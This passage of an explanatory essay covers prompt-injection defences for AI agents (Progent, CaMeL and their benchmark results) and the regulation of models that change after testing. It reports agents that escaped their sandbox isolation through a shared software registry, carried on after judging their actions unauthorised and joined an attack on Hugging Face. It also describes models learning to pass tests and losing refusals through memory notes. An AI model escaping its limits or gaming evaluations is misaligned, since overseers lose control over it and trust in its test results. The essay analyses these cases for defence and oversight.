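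To steal data by injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft. For instance, a company could have one agent read public web pages without access to its files, and another work on the files without access to the web. This separation fails if the first agent writes its findings to a folder that the second one reads, because the untrusted content then reaches the private data. But many useful tasks need all three. Replying to a customer's email about an order means reading a stranger's text, looking up private records and sending a message out.

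Progent, a research system from 2025, applies least privilege to each tool call. Its rules specify which tools an agent may use and with what arguments, so an assistant might be allowed to pay one landlord but nobody else. Narisetty and colleagues, whose firm builds security tools of this kind, tested Progent on part of AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

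That evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the tailored attack used a single handwritten template, and the researchers suspect that its polite wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent's checks are fixed rules, but a language model writes the rules and updates them during the task, so an attacker can manipulate part of the defence. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to the model.

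### Tracking where data came from

A fixed list of permissions treats an email address the same way whether the user typed it or it came from a stranger's message. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), distinguishes the two cases. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

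CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the outside data, and it writes all the steps as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The reading model extracts specific values, such as a name or a date, from outside text, but it has no tools. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and stores each value with a record of its sources and of who may read it.

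Suppose a user asks for Bob's email address to be looked up in a chat channel so that the agent can tell him about a meeting. The planning model writes three steps:

1. Read the messages in the channel.
2. Have the reading model extract Bob's address from them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

A malicious instruction posted in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the plan was complete before either model saw it. But it may cause the reading model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The unchanged plan would then send the message to the wrong person.

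The record of sources deals with this problem. Nikolaou and colleagues rank sources from most to least trusted: text written into the plan, the user's request, the output of outside tools, and anything the reading model extracts. Numbering these levels from 0 to 3, a value computed from several others gets the level of its least trusted source:

level(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = max(level(x₁), …, level(xₙ))

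The address is at level 3. If a rule allows messages only to addresses from the user's request, the interpreter blocks step 3. The record of readers protects secrets in a similar way. If a summary draws on two confidential documents, the interpreter can block sending it to anyone who isn't allowed to read both.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes these as labels for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public or secret). They differ from labels that developers build into a model because a model can learn to ignore a label, while the interpreter applies its rules regardless of what either model outputs.

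However, the label records only where the address came from, so the rule also blocks the message when nobody has tampered with the channel and the address really is Bob's. The user then has to confirm it, or the operator has to loosen the rule.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

CaMeL fixes which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. This applies control-flow integrity to an agent's plan instead of a program's jumps. With suitable rules for tool calls, CaMeL also limits where each piece of data can go. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that none of the kinds of injection it is meant to stop succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended system.

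The guarantee does not cover some important harms. CaMeL does not stop an injection whose only effect is a misleading summary, because no forbidden action takes place. It trusts the user's request, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text may give that text the user's authority. Its developers also demonstrated two ways information can leak indirectly, for example through whether a step causes an error. The guarantee also depends on someone writing the rules and labeling the sources correctly.

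CaMeL works least well on tasks that an agent can't plan in advance. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces 60 tasks that all require this, involving online shopping, software projects and daily errands. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer has to log in first. The table compares several defences on these tasks.

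| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

Meta-SecAlign is a separately trained model, and the other rows use GPT-4o, which is now old. DRIFT, like CaMeL, makes a plan first, but it can approve some changes later. CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with three other models, so the fixed plan is a more likely cause of the failures than a weak planner. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, so the results don't show how CaMeL would do if a user could approve extra steps. Still, a success rate of zero for attackers means little if the agent can't do the job, because attacks would also fail if the agent were switched off.

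Later systems are designed to keep CaMeL's protection while restoring some flexibility. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which also tracks labels but plans one action at a time and hides untrusted results from the planning model. The paper reports a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes newer systems that follow untrusted data through the model's processing or check whether it influenced a sensitive tool-call argument.

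*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possibilities. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that worked without this restriction.

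An attacker could still mislead the model that processes screenshots, and so steer the agent into a branch that the planner had written for a different situation. The agent would not have left its approved plan. Data-oriented programming gets around control-flow integrity in the same way. Rules about data are harder to apply here, because the same click may close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

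### A shared service between isolated agents

All these defences assume that the agent can affect only what its permissions cover. That assumption failed in July 2026, in the cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI where agents left each other notes in a software registry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

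Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but all of them could install software from the registry, a shared service. METR explains that the registry was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. The assumption that agents in separate sandboxes couldn't communicate was wrong. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the registry also had its own internet access, which the agents exploited to get around the limits on theirs. NSO's escape from the iPhone's sandbox also went through a service outside the sandbox.

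A list of each agent's permissions would have looked harmless, because installing software packages is routine in programming. To find the problem, someone would have had to examine what the shared service could do and who else used it. OpenAI has since announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning.

The investigation doesn't show whether these measures would have been enough. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside its scope, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

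### Do strict permissions make the weights unimportant?

Because authority limits the harm, operators of some agents can concentrate on permissions and stop worrying about what the weights might do. Suppose an agent can pay only existing suppliers, up to a total of $200 a day, and a person checks the payments every week. If the payment software enforces the limit, wrong payments can't exceed 7 × $200 = $1,400 between checks, whatever the model does, and most of that money would go to companies that might return it. The operator can work this out without testing the model.

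That proviso is serious for capable agents, which are more likely than weak ones to find a flaw that the sandbox's designers missed. Whether an agent looks for a flaw depends partly on how it tends to behave when it is stuck. OpenAI attributes the July incident to the agents' behaviour as well as to the infrastructure. The agents kept trying to pass tasks that they couldn't solve legitimately, and some carried on after reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised. Permissions and the model's dispositions are therefore not independent safeguards, since a model more inclined to test its limits needs stricter permissions.

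Permissions also limit which kinds of action an agent can take, but not how well it carries them out. An agent allowed to write to customers can give them false information, and one allowed to edit a company's software can introduce a subtle flaw. Both would be acting within their permissions, possibly using only trusted data. Reliably distinguishing good edits from bad ones would require much of the work that the company wants the agent to do.

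Some tasks are difficult to restrict because untrusted text has to determine what the agent does, as with the email that asks the assistant to forward it to accounts. CaMeL and some similar systems ask the user to approve the action. But people who see dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them, and an attacker can try to deceive the user instead of the model. Narisetty and colleagues know of no general account of which of these tasks an agent can do securely, and they call this the deepest open problem in the field.

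Researchers who design secure agents mostly accept that they have to limit what the agents can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), in an abstract quoted by Willison, describes restricting agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". This restriction is reasonable for a travel-booking assistant, but people who want an agent to run their office or write their software want it to handle tasks that nobody has specified in advance.

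When an agent needs broad permissions, its operator can still limit the damage from individual actions. The scaffold can move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, delay large payments by a day, and ask for approval only when a step is hard to reverse. Fewer requests give the user a better chance of reading each one. CaMeLoT can also check an approval rule before a plan starts. In one of its examples, an agent in a security centre may disconnect a computer from the network only after a person has agreed:

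Always(disconnected → approved)

The software examines every path through the plan and rejects the plan if any path breaks the rule. It treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans. When it rejects a plan, it gives the planning model an example of what could go wrong, and the model can add the missing approval. The check verifies that the plan contains an approval step, but the person who approves still has to judge whether to disconnect the computer.

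These measures help less when the harm is hard to notice. A company can easily reverse an agent's software change if it knows the change was bad, but a subtle flaw may pass review and reach customers months before anyone finds it. Preventing this depends on how well the reviewers understand the code and how reliably the model writes it.

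## What a test of a frozen model certifies

When permissions can't rule out a harm, an operator has to rely on evidence about how the model behaves. Much of that evidence comes from tests that companies and government institutes run before a release. If the weights stay frozen, the results still describe the same model. But they also depend on the testers' prompts, tools and scaffold, which may change soon after.

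### The case for a fixed test object

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued for the boundary in a January 2026 article. A company trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and deploys it. Before deployment, a government institute may receive the frozen model, run its own tests and report on its abilities and risks. The report is useful because people then use the same model that the institute tested. It holds until the company releases a new version, which the institute then tests.

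The article illustrates this with an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. According to the article, these findings stay valid through months of use if the weights are frozen. If the weights instead changed each time a user accepted or rejected a suggestion, the model in month six would differ from the one they tested.

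Frozen models already pick things up from memory files and retrieved documents, which is an obvious objection, but the article treats this as different in kind from a change to the weights. It likens undoing what a model picked up this way to "fixing a reference" and undoing a weight change to "brain surgery."

This argument is better than the barrier claim because it doesn't require the weights alone to determine behaviour. It only requires that a test of a fixed object stay informative for longer than a test of a changing one, which is surely true. But for a test result to hold until the next update, it has to hold for every prompt, tool and memory that the product acquires before then.

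### What the result covers

Suppose testers give an agent a set of tasks and count the failures. They are estimating a rate:

r(θ, s, D)

Here θ is the weights and s is the set-up, meaning the system prompt, tools, memory, scaffold and computing budget. D is the range of tasks, and r is the probability that a task drawn from D ends in failure. Freezing the model keeps θ the same, so the test result carries over to a product if s and D also match those in the test, or if there is separate reason to think the differences don't matter.

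Changing s alone can change a score a great deal. SICA's software-repair score, for example, tripled after changes to its scaffold and tools. In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, the agents that did better than single replies on long arithmetic expressions had a different scaffold, but they also had a larger inference budget (the computation spent on producing an answer) because they called the model many times for each expression.

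The budget matters most when correct answers are easy to recognise. If a model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 23% in five attempts and 92% in 50. A tester who allowed only one attempt would therefore underestimate what an attacker who could pay for 50 could do with the same weights.

Regulators know about this problem. The EU has a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires tests to match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects people to use it. Developers can do this by adapting the scaffold, tools, prompts and inference budget, or by training the model further for the test. The indicator also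 records what developers report doing, such as allowing flexible token limits in tests of hacking and five attempts per question in tests on weapons of mass destruction.

The best defence of the Oxford position is that one test result can cover many set-ups if testers look for the most a model can do instead of what it typically does. If experts with a strong scaffold, a large budget and some extra training can't get useful help with a weapon out of a model, a product with a weaker set-up probably won't provide it either.

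The result of testing a frozen model holds only until someone builds a better scaffold than the testers had. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) therefore tells developers to leave a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out an ability the model already has.

The approach also works much better for abilities than for dispositions. We can roughly rank scaffolds by how much they help a model write software, but no scaffold is the strongest for honesty. For example, how often GPT-5.5 stored false memories depended heavily on the style in which Pulipaka and colleagues presented the documents and tools. A tester who had tried only one style would have been badly wrong about the other, and could not have told from the test which style was the worse case.

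Sometimes the tested weights θ differ from those in the product. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the final launch candidates. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, so findings from an early one apply to a slightly different model. The indicator also lists access to "helpful-only" models, which lack the training and filters that make a product refuse harmful requests. These are the right models for testing the limits of an ability, but they are deliberately different from the released product.

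### Stored text compared with changed weights

The Oxford article's distinction between memory and learning looks less sharp when we write both down as equations. Let z be whatever a system carries over from one exchange to the next, x its input and y its output:

y = f(z, x)

z′ = u(z, x, y)

After each exchange, the function u updates the state z to z′, which is the state the next exchange starts from. The state is text for an agent with a notes file and a list of numbers for a model that learns in its weights. In both cases, a test before release covers the first z, but the system in month six runs on a later one.

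The article describes three ways CodeBot might drift if its weights changed during use. It might learn about exploits from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might become less inclined to refuse, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose. It might also come to associate formal, systematic questions with tests and respond to them more cautiously.

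An agent with frozen weights could acquire all of this through its notes. It could save the exploits and a description of what tests tend to look like, then read them in its next session. Shao and colleagues have already observed the loss of refusals in a coding agent that read its own work notes. The article's claim that CodeBot's results stay valid because the model doesn't change through use is therefore correct only for a CodeBot without memory.

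Changing the weights still differs from changing the text in two ways. The article is right that text is easier to repair, and weight changes can probably also take a system further from where it started. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, argues that learning from context mostly recombines concepts the model already has, while learning in the weights can form new ones. That fits the small sorting model that fine-tuning could teach to sort in reverse, although no prefix could. However much text an agent collects, its behaviour stays within what its weights could always have produced from some input, whereas a weight update can add behaviour that no input would have produced before.

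### What freezing secures

Freezing the weights makes tests repeatable, so results from different months can be combined. If testers draw n tasks at random from D and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Suppose one team runs 1,000 tasks in January and another runs 2,000 in June, both with the same set-up and without a failure. The combined 3,000 tasks put the limit at about 0.1%. If the weights had changed in between, the teams would have tested two different models, and the limits would be about 0.3% for the first and 0.15% for the second. Freezing also lets an operator test a repair. If an agent fails on a saved case and succeeds after a change to the system prompt, any difference beyond chance comes from the prompt.

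A frozen model can also be identified by name. GPT-4-0613 refers to one set of weights, so a researcher who reports a flaw in it and a company that investigates the report are discussing the same model. The Oxford article points out that a model that learned continuously would have no natural point where one version ended and the next began. The line could be drawn after a million conversations or after ten million.

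Frozen weights make it easier to investigate an agent's mistakes. If an agent makes a payment it shouldn't have, investigators can load the same weights with the saved context, remove one note or email at a time, and see which removals stop the payment. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires its signatories to do this sort of analysis after a serious incident, including the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs behind them. If the weights had been changing too, investigators would also need a copy from the moment of the payment, and would have to separate the effects of the original training from those of later learning. But freezing preserves only the weights. If nobody logged the context, investigators can't reconstruct what was in it.

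Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, also benefits from frozen weights. If researchers find the internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, the finding holds for that network as long as the weights stay the same. The Oxford article notes that researchers have no mature methods for tracking such features through a long series of updates. They don't need such methods for a frozen network, but they still have to find out which features a new input will activate. The readings from Ye and colleagues' probes, for instance, changed with the style of the text.

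### Models that update their weights in use

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two designs from Google Research that give up frozen weights. The first, Titans, adds a small memory network to a language model. As the model reads, it turns each piece of text into a key and a value, both of which are lists of numbers, and the memory network learns to produce the value when it receives the key. Text that the memory network predicts badly counts as surprising and changes it more. If W is the memory network's weights and S is the running record of surprise, one step looks like this:

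S′ = ηS − λ∇L(W)

W′ = (1 − α)W + S′

L measures how wrong the memory network is about the current text, and ∇L is the direction of change in W that would increase the error fastest, so subtracting it from W reduces the error. The number λ sets how fast the network learns, η sets how much weight earlier surprises keep, and α sets how quickly the network forgets. The model learns how to set these numbers during ordinary training, and the rest of the model stays fixed while people use it.

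Hope, a later design by the same researchers, goes further by replacing fixed parts of the network with blocks that update at different rates, some after every short stretch of text and others much less often. Almost all of its parameters can change during a session. In one experiment, models had to learn two languages with few speakers, Manchu and then Kalamang, from texts in their context. A standard model lost the first language when it moved on to the second. A version of Hope with three levels of updating blocks did almost as well as a model that had to learn only one language.

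These models were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters and the largest complete Hope model had 1.3 billion, although the researchers also fitted the updating blocks into an existing model with about 8 billion. Cost is another obstacle, because companies keep prices down by running many users' requests through one shared copy of the weights, which they can't do if each user's copy is different.

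According to the essay, no frontier model updated its weights while in use in early 2026, and the Oxford article described the technique as still fairly far off for such models. Cursor's Composer comes closer than most products because Cursor updates it often. But Cursor still trains and releases each version as a separate step, so the weights are fixed during any one conversation. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether another company had gone further.

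If a model's weights changed in use, its earlier test results would no longer hold, and it could also lose its safety training. The Oxford article observes that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so whatever makes a model forget old skills could also make it forget to refuse. The essay adds a less obvious risk, similar to Herd's worry about memory, that the model's concepts could shift. Developers train a model to avoid deception as the model understands it at the time. If that understanding later changes, the model may still follow the rule but apply it to different things.

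Testing the model continuously may not solve this problem. The Oxford article warns that a model that learns from every exchange also learns from its tests, and may learn to pass them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* forbids signatories from training on outside evaluators' test runs without permission. A company could follow that rule by giving the evaluators a separate copy of the model and discarding it afterwards. That works well for a single model, but badly for a product in which each customer's copy has changed differently.

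The article also suggests limiting how far a model may drift before retesting, logging what it has learned, and separating the stable parts that hold the safety training from the parts that can learn. Titans already has such a division. But its memory network feeds the fixed part much as a prompt does, so safety training in the fixed part is no more certain to work on the network's output than on an unfamiliar prompt. The article acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

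### Which changes count as a new system

Laws and codes need a rule for when a system has changed enough to require a new assessment. Existing rules differ widely on whether a new scaffold, tool or memory can trigger one.

The narrowest rule is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which deal with companies that modify someone else's model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A new scaffold, tool or memory file involves no training, so it can never reach the threshold, however much it changes what the agent does. The guidelines are not legally binding, and they are meant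 to determine who has to document a model, not whether a product is still safe.

The AI Act has a broader rule for finished systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and medicine. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a provider must have such a system assessed again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, these rules will apply from December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

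This definition doesn't depend on the weights. A new tool counts if it affects compliance, and retraining doesn't count if the provider planned for it. The line is unclear in practice, and as of June 2026 the Commission had not yet published its guidance. Schnurr proposes that the guidance list added tools, new data sources, agent scaffolds and revised system prompts among the changes that can matter. He also advises against reading the rule so broadly that companies stop improving their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that advice, were among the supporters of the series in which his paper appeared. The advice is still reasonable, because developers change prompts and tools all the time.

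One of Schnurr's hypothetical cases shows how a system can become less reliable without anyone altering it. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate how risky an operation is and another to monitor patients afterwards. The second system raises the alarm earlier for patients the first has rated high-risk. The first system's maker then recalibrates it on newer patients, as its approved plan allows. The second system's weights and code stay the same, but the ratings it receives now mean something different. Its alarms may therefore become less reliable, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

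The rule has a more basic gap for general-purpose agents, because it compares a system with the one that passed the first assessment, and general-purpose assistants usually have no such assessment. Schnurr also points out that an agent with tools may end up performing a high-risk task without anyone having decided to use it for that, and that the Act's rule on changed purposes doesn't suit this case.

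The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers to get some changes to medical devices approved in advance. Normally, a manufacturer needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can submit the device with a plan that lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and weighs the benefits and risks. According to officials in the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), the manufacturer doesn't have to resubmit the device if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer makes it by the planned methods and meets the planned performance targets.

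The approval therefore covers a range of versions and the procedure for moving between them. It can even cover a model that keeps learning. In an earlier version of the guidance, the FDA (2024) accepted plans for automatic updates and suggested that manufacturers set boundaries for them. But the changes must be specific enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use. These conditions are feasible for software that reads scans, but they would be much harder to meet for an agent whose users invent new tasks every day.

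The FDA has not yet decided how to treat generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes it as a request for comments with 26 questions, some about agents. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the paper raises the problem of another company updating the model a device runs on. The manufacturer may have changed nothing and may not know that the weights are different.

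The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires signatories to write a report before they release one of the most capable general-purpose models. In it, the company has to justify why the model's risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It has to update the report when it has good reason to think the justification no longer holds, for example because of further training, access to additional tools, a larger inference budget or changes in how products integrate the model. If the company deliberately changes the model itself, it has to finish the new assessment before it releases the change.

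| Rule | What counts as a change | New scaffold or tool | New memory feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on modified general-purpose models | Further training that uses over a third of the original computation | Does not count | Does not count |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or intended purpose | Counts if it has that effect | Counts if it has that effect; learning within limits set in advance is exempt |
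| FDA, medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Counts if it has that effect and no approved plan covers it | Counts if it has that effect and no approved plan covers it |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable models | Anything that seriously undermines the case for accepting the risks | Tools count by name, scaffolds as changed integrations | Counts if it changes what the model can do or tends to do |

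All but the first of these rules are based on effects, which is the right approach if behaviour depends on the whole system. But someone has to notice the effects. An operator's decision to add a memory feature can prompt a new assessment, but the memory then fills up without anyone making a decision. The shop's agent that learned to hand out refunds had its memory from the first day, and nobody changed its weights, scaffold, tools or instructions between month one and month six.

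Regular checks would help with this. Schnurr suggests that the Commission could require a periodic review of whether many small updates add up to a substantial one, although companies would have to bear the cost. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* already requires a new report every six months for a company's most capable models, but a company may skip it if the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed since the last one. A developer often can't see how customers have built the model into their products, let alone what the agents in those products have written in their notes. It could repeat its earlier tests on the same weights, get the same results and conclude that nothing had changed.
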